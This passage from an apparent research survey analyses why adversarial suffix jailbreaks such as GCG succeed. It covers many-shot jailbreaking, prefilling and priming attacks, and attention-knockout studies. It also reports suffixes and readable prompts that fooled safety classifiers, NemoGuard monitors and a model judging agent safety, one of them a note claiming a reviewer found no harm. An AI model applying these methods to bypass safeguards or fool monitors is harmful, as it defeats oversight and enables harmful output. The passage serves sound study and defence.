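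Other results also suggest that it is too strong to call preference-optimised models as a class nearly immune. Su and colleagues got a GCG success rate of 53% on models trained by preference optimisation, and Zou and colleagues' single suffix worked on 84% of new requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. Different requests and judges explain some of the disagreement. The trigger study replaced Zou and colleagues' random choice of requests with a more varied set, because the original collection is repetitive (25 of its requests contain the word "bomb").

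The difference between the two groups is hard to reconcile with the original competing-objectives explanation. Wei and colleagues partly attribute the vulnerability to the drift penalty in reinforcement learning, yet models trained in roughly this way resisted best. Supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty and uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining.

The hypothesis can still explain the difference if preference optimisation penalises compliance more strongly. In the earlier worked example, doubling the reward term means that a suffix has to raise the base term by 10 instead of 4 to make compliance as likely as refusal. But this explanation predicts that preference optimisation will also do better on matched data, unless the training failed.

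Mismatched generalisation fits the pattern more easily. On this view, a model's vulnerability depends on how many strange and hostile prompts its safety data covered, and red-teaming adds such prompts. Models trained on the same data by different methods would then be about equally vulnerable, as the 1.3-billion-parameter pair was. The copy of Llama 2 Chat would be vulnerable because it had learned what a refusal looks like without learning the range of prompts it should refuse. This explanation is inferred from a few uncontrolled comparisons, since the study didn't vary coverage while holding the training method fixed.

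Some of the resistant models may also resist mainly because effective suffixes are hard to search for. Jain and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning made a model's output less sensitive to tiny changes in unsafe inputs, and that preference optimisation and unlearning reduced this sensitivity most. Lower sensitivity gives GCG less gradient information to guide its search. A failed search would then be weak evidence that no effective suffix exists, and the trigger study explicitly leaves open whether one does.

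### Safety inside the language-modelling objective

Developers added safety training to all these models after pretraining. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) put some of it into pretraining. They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words and inserted a short verdict after each one, marking it as safe or naming the kind of harm it contained. Each unsafe verdict came with a marker that ends the text. A model trained on these documents has to predict the verdicts as well as the rest of the text, so judging safety becomes part of text prediction.

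The team pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on instructions and safety examples. In some versions, the fine-tuning responses contained verdicts too, including one on the user's prompt at the very start. All versions almost always refused plain harmful requests. Under attack, these were the shares of requests that got a harmful answer, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge:

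| Where the verdicts appeared | GCG, DirectHarm4 requests | GCG, AdvBench requests | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 21.2% | 35.7% | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 22.4% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 4.9% | 7.4% | 17.7% |
| Both | 2.9% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

Adding verdicts only to the pretraining data did not reduce GCG's success on one set of requests, and GCG succeeded considerably more often on the other. Li and colleagues attribute this failure to the difference between pretraining text and chat data. Fine-tuning on chat responses without verdicts presumably trained the model to omit them. Including safety in the language-modelling objective therefore doesn't protect a model by itself, because the model also has to apply the learned behaviour in chat.

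The other rows are harder to reconcile with the idea that language modelling inherently conflicts with safety. In these rows, the model learned through next-token prediction that a verdict follows every segment and that the text ends after an unsafe one, so stopping became a plausible way to continue. On AdvBench, this training cut GCG's success rate from 35.7% to 7.4%, and starting it in pretraining cut the rate to 1.6%. Whether text prediction works against safety seems to depend on the kind of text the model has learned to predict.

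How often the verdicts come probably matters as well. In an experiment with smaller models (360 million parameters), GCG succeeded on 0.7% of AdvBench requests when verdicts came at most 100 words apart, and on 22% to 31% when the limit was 200 words or more. Frequent verdicts give a model repeated chances to stop after a bad opening, which was also the aim of Qi and colleagues' recovery training.

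The difficulty of the GCG test depends on which response the suffix was optimised to produce. If a model begins with a verdict on the prompt, a suffix optimised only for "Sure, here is" would have to overcome that format as well as the safety training. A tougher attack would aim for a false "safe" verdict followed by an agreement. The team tested something similar in a separate artificial setting by prefilling the response with a "safe" verdict. The attack succeeded on 44.2% of requests when the model had learned verdicts only in fine-tuning, and on 7.6% when it had also learned them in pretraining. So a false first verdict didn't usually stop later verdicts from working, at least in a very small model with simple questions.

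The same artificial setting shows why removing harmful text from pretraining may not resolve the conflict between text prediction and safety. Li and colleagues invented a world of medical compounds and their effects. They classed a statement that a compound causes heart failure as harmless, but classed naming a compound for someone who wants to cause heart failure as harmful. They then removed every harmful statement from pretraining. Under prefilling, the model still answered 30.6% of harmful questions, because it could reverse the harmless statements it had learned. Ordinary text prediction can therefore produce a harmful continuation that appears nowhere in the training text. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought the attack's success rate close to zero, but it also reduced accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

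### Models with no response to continue

Some models, such as the classifiers that screen prompts for a chat model, label text instead of writing responses. Many of these classifiers derive from BERT, an older type of language model that processes a whole text at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (2026) traces how GCG causes four of them to mislabel prompts. To find which internal states cause the wrong label, it mainly uses activation patching, which copies states from one run of a network into another and checks whether the output changes.

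The same two-stage process appeared in all four classifiers. Feed-forward neurons in early layers first produce a misleading signal at the suffix's positions, and attention then carries that signal to the rest of the text. Separate GCG searches found suffixes that activated the same small set of interpretable neurons. The researchers used these neurons' meanings to write readable prompts that exploited the same weakness, and the prompts also worked against NemoGuard safety monitors about ten times larger.

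A readable prompt can have the same effect, so the suffix probably exploits shortcuts the classifiers have learned rather than random noise in one network. These shortcuts are features that usually appear in safe prompts but don't make a prompt safe. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness in current safeguard models, which rely too heavily on particular keywords and perform much worse when the distribution of keywords changes.

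Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *FlipJev*, tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. Jev is a newer kind of model that returns decisions without writing text. A developer supplies a question with fixed answer options, and the model returns a probability for each. The team searched for short strings that would turn a correct "yes" into "no" when added to a document. The strings could not contain words about the subject of the question, so the right answer stayed the same. These are adversarial suffixes in a looser sense than elsewhere, since most questions were ordinary ones, such as whether a news item was about sport.

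On nine datasets, one suffix per dataset flipped 43% of 264 unseen documents, while a neutral note flipped none. Liu and colleagues then asked whether Jev was obeying the suffixes as instructions or reacting to a surface pattern, meaning particular words that shift the answer whatever they request. In a fresh run, they altered the suffixes and counted the flipped yes-or-no answers:

| Text added to the document | Answers flipped |
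|---|---|
| Original suffix | 46% |
| Original suffix, with a warning in the developer's question to ignore instructions in the document | 59% |
| Suffix with its answer word changed to the opposite | 3% |
| Suffix without a word that requests nothing | 4% |
| Suffix without its answer word | 0% |
| Suffix with its tokens shuffled | 0% |

Several of these rows fit either explanation, because shuffling an instruction's words or removing the answer it asks for would also stop it from making sense. The stronger evidence is that plain commands to give the wrong answer flipped no answers in 10,240 paired tests, and that the warning did not help overall.

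The warning's effect varied by dataset. On five datasets, it raised the number of flips from 80 to 148 out of 150, apparently because it shared words with the suffixes and so completed the pattern. On the other four, it cut flips from 42 to 7 out of 114, as expected if those suffixes worked partly as instructions or claims. On the first five, the suffixes changed none of the 150 answers when the team asked the same question as a choice between named options. This also suggests a surface pattern, because an instruction in the document should have affected both formats.

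The suffix's meaning probably mattered more when Jev judged whether an AI agent's recorded actions were safe. The best suffix for this task was a mostly readable note stating that a reviewer had found no harm. It changed Jev's verdict to safe on 9 of 30 unseen unsafe records, while neutral text of the same length had almost no effect.

The BERT classifiers and Jev don't write responses, so a suffix can't work by forcing an affirmative opening for them to continue. Yet optimised suffixes change their decisions, so suffix attacks don't always depend on competition with text generation. Earlier GCG results on spam and film reviews also suggested this, and the classifier study also traces an internal cause. Text prediction may still play a part, since BERT learned many of its features by filling in missing words during pretraining.

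Chat models may still fail for a different reason than classifiers. GCG could exploit a shortcut in a classifier but a tendency to continue text in a chat model. A suffix can also change how BERT represents the request itself, which it can't do in a chat model, because only BERT lets tokens attend to later ones. An attack on a classifier succeeds once the label changes, whereas a chat model must still write the harmful answer. Comparisons with Jev are even more limited because outsiders can't inspect its internal states.

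The classifier results could apply more directly to chat models if refusal in a chat model works much like classification. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training embeds in the model a classifier that determines whether it refuses. A suffix might then switch the classifier's decision through a learned shortcut, and instruction following and text prediction would produce the answer. In BERT, early feed-forward neurons create the misleading signal and attention carries it. Nobody has yet shown whether the displacement that Ben-Tov and colleagues measured in chat models begins with similar neurons.

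## How a suffix changes what the context suggests

Unlike a classifier, a chat model continues text, so a suffix might work by making the whole prompt look like the start of a text in which nobody refuses. This context contamination would explain how text prediction could override refusal, as the competing-objectives hypothesis proposes.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase appears in two 2023 papers from the University of California, Riverside. In *Jailbreak in pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) attacked models that accept images as well as text. They paired a vague, harmless question with an image that looks innocent to a person but that the model's image encoder treats like a picture of something forbidden. They call the context contaminated once the model has given one toxic answer, because it then tends to answer further harmful questions in plain text. They also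 write that the image itself contaminates the context by steering the model towards a subject. The paper first appeared in July 2023 but cites work from that September, so these passages may come from a revision.

The October survey by Shayegani and colleagues defines context contamination as setting up the context so that the output an attacker wants becomes more likely later. Its examples include a prompt with a forged message in which ChatGPT accepts the attacker's scenario, Wei and colleagues' prefix injection, and the GCG suffix. The survey credits the term to a 2023 paper with the same first author, almost certainly *Jailbreak in pieces*. Neither text shows whether anyone used the term earlier.

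A toxic first answer can explain why a model keeps complying, but a suffix has to get it to comply in the first place. The suffix could do this by serving as evidence about who is speaking, or by leading the model to produce a few compliant words that make further compliance more likely.

### The suffix as evidence about the speaker

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of author and document, and a model has to infer which kind it is processing to predict the text well. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses this to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. When documents stay on one theme over a long stretch, a model must infer the theme to predict the next token. Given a prompt full of examples, it then infers what they have in common. The researchers reproduced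 the effect with small networks trained on artificial text.

The same reasoning can apply to a suffix. Suppose, as in Wolf and colleagues' existence proof, that the model's predictions mix two sources. Here they are speaker $A$, who answers everything, and speaker $R$, who refuses harmful requests. After a request $x$ and a suffix $s$, Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

$$\frac{P(A\mid x,s)}{P(R\mid x,s)}=\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(R\mid x)}\times\frac{P(s\mid x,A)}{P(s\mid x,R)}$$

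The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the suffix fits a conversation with $A$ than one with $R$. In an invented example, the request alone gives speaker $A$ a weight of 2%, and $A$ complies 95% of the time while $R$ complies 1% of the time.

| Added text | Likelihood ratio | Weight on speaker $A$ | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or text that fits both speakers equally | 1 | 2% | 3% |
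| Weak evidence for $A$ | 10 | 17% | 17% |
| Strong evidence for $A$ | 100 | 67% | 64% |

A 20-token suffix reaches a ratio of 100 if each token is, on average, only about 26% more likely under $A$ than under $R$. Because only the ratio matters, even gibberish that both speakers would almost never write could count as strong evidence.

The account is weaker when neither speaker would ever write the string, because the ratio then depends on how the network happens to extrapolate to text unlike its training data. The formula still holds, but saying that "the suffix suggests a compliant speaker" may do little more than restate that the suffix works. The account becomes informative if it predicts something else, such as that the suffix also changes answers to harmless requests or still works in a different position. A more direct test would estimate the ratio by comparing the probability a pretrained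 model assigns to the suffix in transcripts where the assistant complies and in those where it refuses.

### The model's own words as context

The model's own words start to contaminate the context only after the first response token. In the example, suppose $A$ opens with "Sure, here is" 90% of the time and $R$ does so 1% of the time. That opening multiplies the odds of $A$ over $R$ by 90. It raises the weight on $A$ from 2% to 65% with no suffix, and from 67% to over 99% after the suffix with a ratio of 100. The effects of the suffix and the opening on the odds therefore multiply, and a suffix too weak to secure compliance by itself could still make an affirmative opening likely enough for the model's own words to begin shifting the weight toward $A$.

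Kwon's attention experiment supports this part of the account, and shallow alignment would strengthen the effect. The words can also come from an earlier response in the conversation. Miao, Li and colleagues report in *Response Attack* that such a response can steer later ones towards prohibited content.

Many of Ben-Tov and colleagues' GCG suffixes still helped the attack after prefilling, so the model's own words can't explain the whole effect. The rest could come from evidence about the speaker, or from suppression or displacement.

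### Suffixes as features

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, argue that adversarial suffixes can carry meaningful features, such as a writing style, that dominate the response. The first version, *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too!* (2024), explains that the idea came from noticing that GCG suffixes occasionally produced answers in a particular format, such as numbered points.

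The researchers had Llama 2 rewrite the answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts as either poems or numbered points, then removed anything harmful. For each style, they optimised a single suffix that made a model produce the restyled answers. They added each suffix to 500 other harmless prompts to see whether the style appeared, and to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench to see whether the model complied. GPT-4 Turbo judged both the style and the compliance.

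| Model | Style the suffix was built for | Harmless prompts answered in that style | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Poem | 88.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Numbered points | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Poem | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Numbered points | 88.4% | 88.3% |

Llama 2 answered none of the harmful requests without a suffix, but about two thirds of them with a suffix optimised only on harmless text. When Zhao and colleagues used arbitrary vectors instead of real tokens for the suffix, the numbered-points version succeeded on 99.4% of requests and the poem version on 3.8%. On Llama 3 8B, the rates were 93.6% and 5.4%.

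Numbered points may work where poems fail mainly because they rule out the usual opening of a refusal, much as Wei and colleagues' ban on apologies did. A model can refuse in verse, but Llama 2 Chat usually starts a refusal with "I cannot", which has no natural place in a response that has to begin with "1." Zhao and colleagues suggest another link, that many harmful requests call for step-by-step instructions. Either way, the poem result shows that a suffix can control a response's style almost completely without weakening refusal.

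They then reversed the procedure, optimising suffixes on 1,000 harmful requests with harmful answers and adding them to harmless prompts. One suffix made answers look like programs in the language BASIC, and another made them repeat themselves. Each style appeared in 54% to 63% of the answers to harmless prompts, and each suffix succeeded on about 90% of harmful requests. A suffix made of real tokens produced bullet points on 78.6% of harmless prompts and harmful answers to 77.8% of harmful requests on Llama 2. A storytelling suffix succeeded on 93.5% of harmful requests but produced the storytelling style only 28.6% of the time.

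So a suffix can produce a style without jailbreaking the model, as the poem suffix did, or jailbreak the model without producing the style, as the storytelling suffix mostly did. Zhao and colleagues found their examples by reading responses, and they acknowledge that some suffixes had no recognisable style. Most of the suffixes in this experiment came from their own search method, so the results show what an adversarial suffix can contain, but not what a typical GCG suffix contains.

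Their measurements of the network's final internal state fit these mixed results. They took the state produced by a prompt and suffix together and correlated it with the state produced by each alone. With the poem suffix, the combined state was closer to the prompt's (0.95) than to the suffix's (0.54). The numbered-points suffix reversed the order (0.47 and 0.78), as did GCG suffixes built for single requests (0.57 and 0.73). Adding a row of exclamation marks left the state almost unchanged. Successful suffixes dominate the final state, but correlations can't show whether they do so by carrying a feature or by reducing the request's influence.

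In a last experiment, Zhao and colleagues used no suffix and instead fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 harmless examples, varying their style. The model then answered 99.2% of harmful requests if the examples imitated the BASIC suffix's style and 72.7% if they used numbered points, compared with 4.9% for poems and 0.5% for ordinary answers. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so this isn't context contamination, but it shows that a particular harmless style can weaken refusal without any strange tokens. That makes it more plausible that style also contributed to the effect in the suffix experiments.

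### Many-shot jailbreaking

Evidence about the speaker is much easier to study when a person can read it. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real request. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested this attack on models from several developers, mainly Claude 2.0. The attack had no effect on Claude 2.0 with five exchanges but worked consistently with 256.

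The effect grew in a regular way. With $n$ examples, the average negative log-probability of a harmful response followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log P(\text{harmful response}\mid n\text{ examples})\bigr]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

$C$ sets the starting difficulty, $\alpha$ sets how fast the examples take effect, and $K$ is the level the curve approaches with unlimited examples. With made-up values of $C=8$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $K=0$, the left side is 2 after 16 examples, a typical probability of about 14%, and 1 after 64 examples, or about 37%. If safety training doubled $C$, the attacker would need 64 examples instead of 16 to reach 14%.

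Anil and colleagues found that safety training, whether by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, made a harmful response less likely at the start but did not reduce $\alpha$, even when the training included many-shot attacks. Power laws also described how models learned unrelated, harmless tasks from examples. The attack therefore seems to rely on ordinary in-context learning, which comes from text prediction and which developers want to keep. It is one of the best candidates in this report for a jailbreak in which text prediction outweighs safety.

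The pattern has a natural Bayesian explanation, in which safety training lowers the initial weight on the compliant speaker and each example restores some of it. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) turns this into a formula with separate terms for the initial weight and for how efficiently the model learns from examples. The formula accurately predicted when examples would bring back a behaviour that had been suppressed through fine-tuning or preference optimisation. The two-speaker model above is too simple, however, because in it each example multiplies the odds by a constant, so resistance would fade exponentially, faster than a power law.

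The content of the examples mattered as well as their number. When the final request involved deception, examples only about discrimination failed, while a mix from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. Varied examples are stronger evidence than narrow ones that the speaker will answer any kind of question. If the added tokens merely disrupted the model, this variety wouldn't matter.

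However, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, varied the topic, format, instruction style and density of examples in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, and concluded that context length was the main factor in success. A success rate that rises with the number of examples therefore doesn't by itself establish that models respond to the examples' meaning. The comparison between narrow and varied examples is better evidence because it changes the content while keeping the number of examples the same.

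Anil and colleagues also combined their attack with a GCG suffix, adding the suffix to each example. The suffix greatly increased the probability of a harmful response when there were no examples, but it helped much less in longer prompts. An instruction to start with an affirmative phrase helped at every length they tested. If the suffix were general evidence of a compliant speaker, repeating it should have strengthened its effect, or at least preserved it. The team suspects that the suffix's effect depends on its exact position, and weakens as added examples change that position. They did not optimise a new suffix for the longer prompts, so a different string might have worked. But the result is evidence against treating the GCG suffix as a compressed version of many compliant examples.

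### Priming with unrelated text

An experimenter can separate the effect of the added text's meaning from the effect of simply disturbing the prompt by changing the text's content while keeping its amount, position and format the same. If meaning matters, the response should change in a direction that fits the content. *Into the Gray Zone*, by Hung, Yang and colleagues, reports such an effect: text about a field such as chemistry selectively weakens refusal of harmful requests in that field.

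*Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (Abram, 2026) made a cleaner comparison, though with a harmless task. Abram asked three Claude models to choose 20 historical or fictional dinner guests. The prompt first gave five examples in which someone thought of a number. The numbers were arbitrary, lucky, linked to emergencies or used as extremist codes, depending on the condition, and one condition replaced them with nonsense words. Abram ran each condition 100 times and counted guests from categories such as authoritarian rulers and fictional villains.

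The smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, chose much the same guests in every condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted towards darker figures and, after the extremist codes, occasionally listed only Nazi leaders. Claude Opus 4.6 shifted the same way, but only a quarter to half as much. Five numbers would not lead a model to choose those guests unless the numbers' associations had carried over, so the extremist condition is good evidence of contamination by meaning.

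In other conditions, the examples seemed to disrupt Sonnet's responses. Its choices became somewhat darker after any examples, including lucky numbers. After the nonsense words, it produced more nonsense in about 40% of responses and abandoned the dinner party. Abram calls the effect of having any examples "structural contamination" and the effect of their associations "semantic contamination". Comparing the extremist codes with an empty prompt measures both effects together, so the arbitrary numbers are a better baseline.

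Abram suggests that larger models are more susceptible because they have richer cultural associations, but testing three models from one developer can't establish this. The task also involved no harmful request, so the study doesn't show that such associations weaken refusal. The nonsense words may be a closer comparison for GCG suffixes, but the model responded to those words by copying the form of what it had read. Adversarial suffixes have the more specific effect of getting the model to answer the request.

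### Moving the string before the request

Evidence about a speaker should count wherever it appears in the prompt. *Beyond Suffixes* partly tests this by comparing adversarial strings placed at the start of the prompt with strings placed at the end. Neither position worked better overall across its five models. The start worked better on Qwen2.5-7B (60% against 45%), and the end worked better on Mistral 7B (94% against 71%).

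These rates don't show whether a string still works when it is moved, because the search produced new strings for each position. The study also tested each finished string in the other position, but it counted a request as broken if either position worked. On Vicuna, this raised the success rate of strings built to go first from 83% to 99%, so for 16% of requests the string worked only in the position it wasn't optimised for. Vicuna is easy to jailbreak, though, and a second attempt of any kind might have helped. On Llama 2, the second position added only one percentage point.

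When a successful string came before the request rather than after it, attention in most layers stayed mainly on the request. An optimised string can therefore cause a jailbreak without drawing attention away from the request, at least when it comes first and can alter how the model encodes the request. This does not show that the string's meaning causes the jailbreak, because the string might change the encoding as readable context would or simply disrupt it.

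### Warnings that weaken refusal

Diffusion language models don't write from left to right. They start with a masked response and fill in its tokens in a flexible order, so text can already stand after the answer while the model is producing it. Mo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrustLDM*, placed different sentences in that position and measured how often four such models gave harmful answers. One kind of sentence warned about the consequences of the harmful task, and another simply stated that the text above it was the requested answer. These are the rates for 50 harmful requests, averaged over six orders of filling in the tokens:

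| Model | Nothing after the answer | Warning | Statement that the answer is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 3% | 36% | 73% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 2% | 25% | 72% |
| LLaDA-MoE | 0% | 5% | 9% |
| Dream | 0% | 5% | 11% |

On a second set of requests, the warning raised the rate from at most 3% to between 4% and 29%. The sample warning that Mo and colleagues print disapproves of the harmful task, but it begins by describing what people could do "with a strategy for" it, so it reads like a comment on an answer that already exists. A model that fills the gap between the request and the warning with whatever text fits best would then write that answer. The increase therefore doesn't prove that any added text would have the same effect.

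The sentence's meaning contaminates the answer indirectly, through what it implies about the missing text, while its moral message has little effect. The order in which models fill in the text supports this explanation. With the statement that the answer is above, models that worked backwards from the end gave harmful answers 54% of the time, compared with 40% for those that worked forwards. To rule out disturbance, the experiment would also need unrelated sentences of the same length in the same position.

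A warning had the opposite effect in Anil and colleagues' work. When the prompt contained 205 examples of harmful answers, Claude 2.0 gave harmful responses 61% of the time. Placing text before and after the prompt that cautioned the model about jailbreaks cut that rate to 2%, while adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. The warning addressed the model directly and didn't imply that an answer had been given. The contrast suggests that models respond to a text's role in the document as well as to whether it approves of harm. Diffusion models are a distant comparison for GCG, though, because the sentences were readable and came after the answer, where an ordinary chat model has nothing to read yet.

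### Making a model follow a passage

The closest comparison with a jailbreak suffix comes from an experiment with no harmful requests. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave models passages containing a false claim, such as that the BBC developed macOS. They kept only the cases where a model answered from its own belief instead of the passage. They then used GCG to find a 20-token suffix for the passage that would make the model give the false answer.

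| Added to the passage | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random tokens | 29.0% | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| Best of ten written instructions | 96.0% | 68.9% | 99.4% |
| Optimised suffix | 100% | 98.0% | 97.8% |

Simply disturbing the prompt with random tokens reproduces a noticeable share of the effect on Llama but very little of it on the other two models.

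To test whether the suffix itself encoded the false answer, Ho and colleagues kept the suffix and changed the passage. When they deleted the passage, models gave the planted answer at most 5% of the time. When they replaced the planted answer with another name of the same type, the models gave the new name in 90.3%, 73.6% and 59.4% of cases, compared with 3% to 8% without the suffix. The search had targeted one answer, but it found a string that made the models give whatever answer the passage stated.

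This is the clearest demonstration that a meaningless-looking string can change how a model uses the other text in its context. It doesn't show that the string has a meaning, because the results would be the same whether the string acted as a hidden instruction to trust the document or just happened to weaken the model's reliance on its own beliefs. A jailbreak suffix could similarly lead the model to act on the request instead of on its training to refuse, although Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that GCG suffixes crowd out the request suggests a different mechanism. Ho and colleagues' setup also differs from a jailbreak in that the question came after the suffix, so the suffix could affect how the model read it.

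The effect was also narrow on Llama, where a suffix optimised for one question carried over to only 16.3% of questions that followed from the false fact, such as which country the developer of macOS is based in. A broad Bayesian update about the world or the document's author would have changed more of these answers. On Gemma the figure was 76.5%, so the breadth of the effect varies by model.

Ho and colleagues then asked the same question again in the next turn, with the model's false answer still in the conversation. Mistral repeated its answer 87.9% of the time, but Gemma did so only 32.4% of the time and Llama 17.4%, and Llama often wrote that its first answer had been wrong. When a written instruction had produced the false answer, Llama repeated it 81.2% of the time. A model's earlier words therefore did not by themselves determine what it wrote next. Those words may have more influence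 within a single response than across a conversation, because a false fact is easier to retract than a half-finished harmful answer, and a new turn gives the model a natural place to correct itself.

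## Interventions on attention inside the model

Changing a prompt can show that a suffix alters how a model uses its context, but several internal changes could produce the same responses. With an open model, researchers can keep the prompt fixed and change one computation inside the network while it runs. If the model then refuses where it had complied, the attack depended on that computation. Most of this work on suffixes concerns attention, because a suffix can affect the position where the response begins only through attention.

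### Knockout, patching and scaling

Attention knockout stops one group of tokens from passing information to another. The usual method sets the attention scores between the two groups to minus infinity before the network converts scores into weights, which makes those weights zero. The weights at each position still have to add up to one, so the remaining ones grow. If $S$ is the set of suffix positions and $a_{i,j}$ is the weight that position $i$ originally gave to position $j$, the new weight on any position outside the suffix is

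$$a'_{i,j}=\frac{a_{i,j}}{1-\sum_{s\in S}a_{i,s}}$$

Suppose a chat template token gives 70% of its attention to the suffix, 5% to the request and 25% to everything else. Knocking out its attention to the suffix raises the request's share to about 17%. The knockout removes what the suffix supplied and also increases attention to the request. If the attack then fails, it needed the path from the suffix to that token, but either change could have caused the failure.

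Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model refuses a request without a suffix but answers it with one. Copying one head's output from the answering run into the refusing run tests whether that output is enough to cause compliance. Copying in the other direction tests whether compliance depends on the head's original output. Several heads can do the same job, so one head's output can be sufficient for compliance without being necessary. Similar redundancy may explain why Kwon found that Qwen2.5-1.5B kept refusing plain harmful requests whichever single head was turned off.

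Head scaling multiplies an attention head's output by a number $w$. Setting $w=0$ removes the head, and a value above one amplifies it. Changing $w$ shows which way the head pushes the response. But amplifying a head fivefold creates states that the network may never produce on its own, so the result shows what the head can do, which may differ from what it does during a real attack.

All three methods need a control, such as the same operation on randomly chosen heads, because damaging a network can also change its answers.

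### Blocking the suffix's path to the response

Ben-Tov and colleagues used knockout to study how GCG suffixes affect Gemma 2 2B. They took 1,200 suffixes from 300 runs of the search, including strings saved at intermediate steps, so the set contained both weak and strong suffixes. When they stopped the chat template tokens from attending to the suffix, most of the attacks failed, even though the template tokens could still attend to the request and the response tokens could still attend directly to the suffix.

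So the suffix has its main effect before the model writes anything, by changing the model's state at the template tokens. This fits the forced-opening explanation and the competing explanations equally well. The model predicts the first word of its response from its state at the last template token, so a suffix that only made the response begin with "Sure, here is" would also have to work through that position.

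Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore repeated the knockout with an affirmative opening already in place. According to the forced-opening reading, the suffix is no longer needed at that point, so blocking its path to the template tokens should make little difference. The knockout still defeated most attacks. Later response tokens continue to attend to the template tokens, so the suffix's effect on those tokens still influences the response after the opening. In the notation used earlier, the suffix raises $P(H\mid A)$, the chance of a harmful answer given an affirmative opening, as well as the chance of the opening itself.

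Knocking out part of a working attack can only make it fail, so some of these failures may simply result from damage to the network. The comparison between GCG suffixes and a row of exclamation marks under prefilling avoids this problem because it leaves the network unchanged, and it supports the same conclusion. Together, the two results are strong evidence against the simple forced-opening reading, at least for this small model. A looser version, in which the "opening" includes the next dozen tokens or so, could still be true.

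The result is less informative about how the suffix affects the template tokens. The suffix could pass them a hidden instruction or a signal that weakens refusal. It could also draw their attention away from the request, which would fit the result because knockout restores that attention.

### The dominance score

To measure how far the suffix takes over, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the output of attention at the last template token into the contributions of earlier tokens. Let $Y_j$ be what all the heads in one layer bring in from position $j$, so that the layer's total attention output is $Y=\sum_j Y_j$. For a group of tokens $T$, such as the suffix or the request, add the contributions to get $Y_T$. Within a given prompt and layer, the group's dominance score is proportional to the dot product of its contribution with the total:

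$$D_T\propto\langle Y_T,\,Y\rangle,\qquad \sum_T\langle Y_T,\,Y\rangle=\lVert Y\rVert^2$$

The second equation means that the groups divide a fixed total among them. In a two-dimensional example, the suffix contributes $(3,1)$, the request $(0.5,-1)$ and everything else $(0.5,0)$. These contributions sum to $(4,0)$, and their dot products with that sum are 12, 2 and 2, so the suffix accounts for 75% of the output and the request for 12.5%. Attention weights alone would be a worse measure, because a token can receive a lot of attention and still contribute almost nothing to the output.

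Ben-Tov and colleagues call it hijacking when a suffix crowds out the request by this measure, as GCG suffixes do. Hijacking also helps to explain universality, since a suffix that crowds out whatever comes before it should work on many requests, regardless of their content. Across the 1,200 suffixes, the correlation between a suffix's dominance and its success rate over the 741 requests was 0.55.

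A correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the variation in universality unexplained. The 1,200 suffixes are also not all independent, because each search supplied four on average. As a search progresses, its suffixes probably become both more dominant and more successful, which would produce some correlation even if dominance didn't cause the success.

Weakening the effect is a better test, because it changes the suffix's dominance without changing the suffix. When Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the hijacking while the model ran, attack success fell from 60% to between 9% and 24%. The 60% reflects the mix of prompts in the test set, not GCG's typical success rate, but the relative fall of 60% to 85% is large. Strong contributions from the suffix are therefore a cause of its success, whatever those contributions contain.

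*Attention Slipping* (2025) describes a similar loss of attention to the harmful request. It reports that two existing defences worked to the extent that they restored this attention, and it proposes a defence that restores it directly by rescaling the attention scores:

$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of token $j$, and a temperature $\tau$ below one concentrates attention on the tokens with the highest scores. With two tokens that score 2 and 1, lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0.5 changes the attention split from 73:27 to 88:12. This increases attention to the request only where its tokens already score higher than the suffix's, and would reduce it where the suffix's tokens score higher.

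Attention may be only part of the mechanism. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compared two ways of disabling layers whose internal states looked typical of jailbreaks. Skipping only the attention components left 39 jailbreaks that still produced harmful answers, substantially more than skipping the layers' whole output, which includes the feed-forward blocks. But skipping a whole layer also does more general damage, and the test counted a disrupted response as a successful defence, so the difference may partly arise because a badly damaged model gives fewer usable answers of any kind.

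### Suffix tokens as attention sinks

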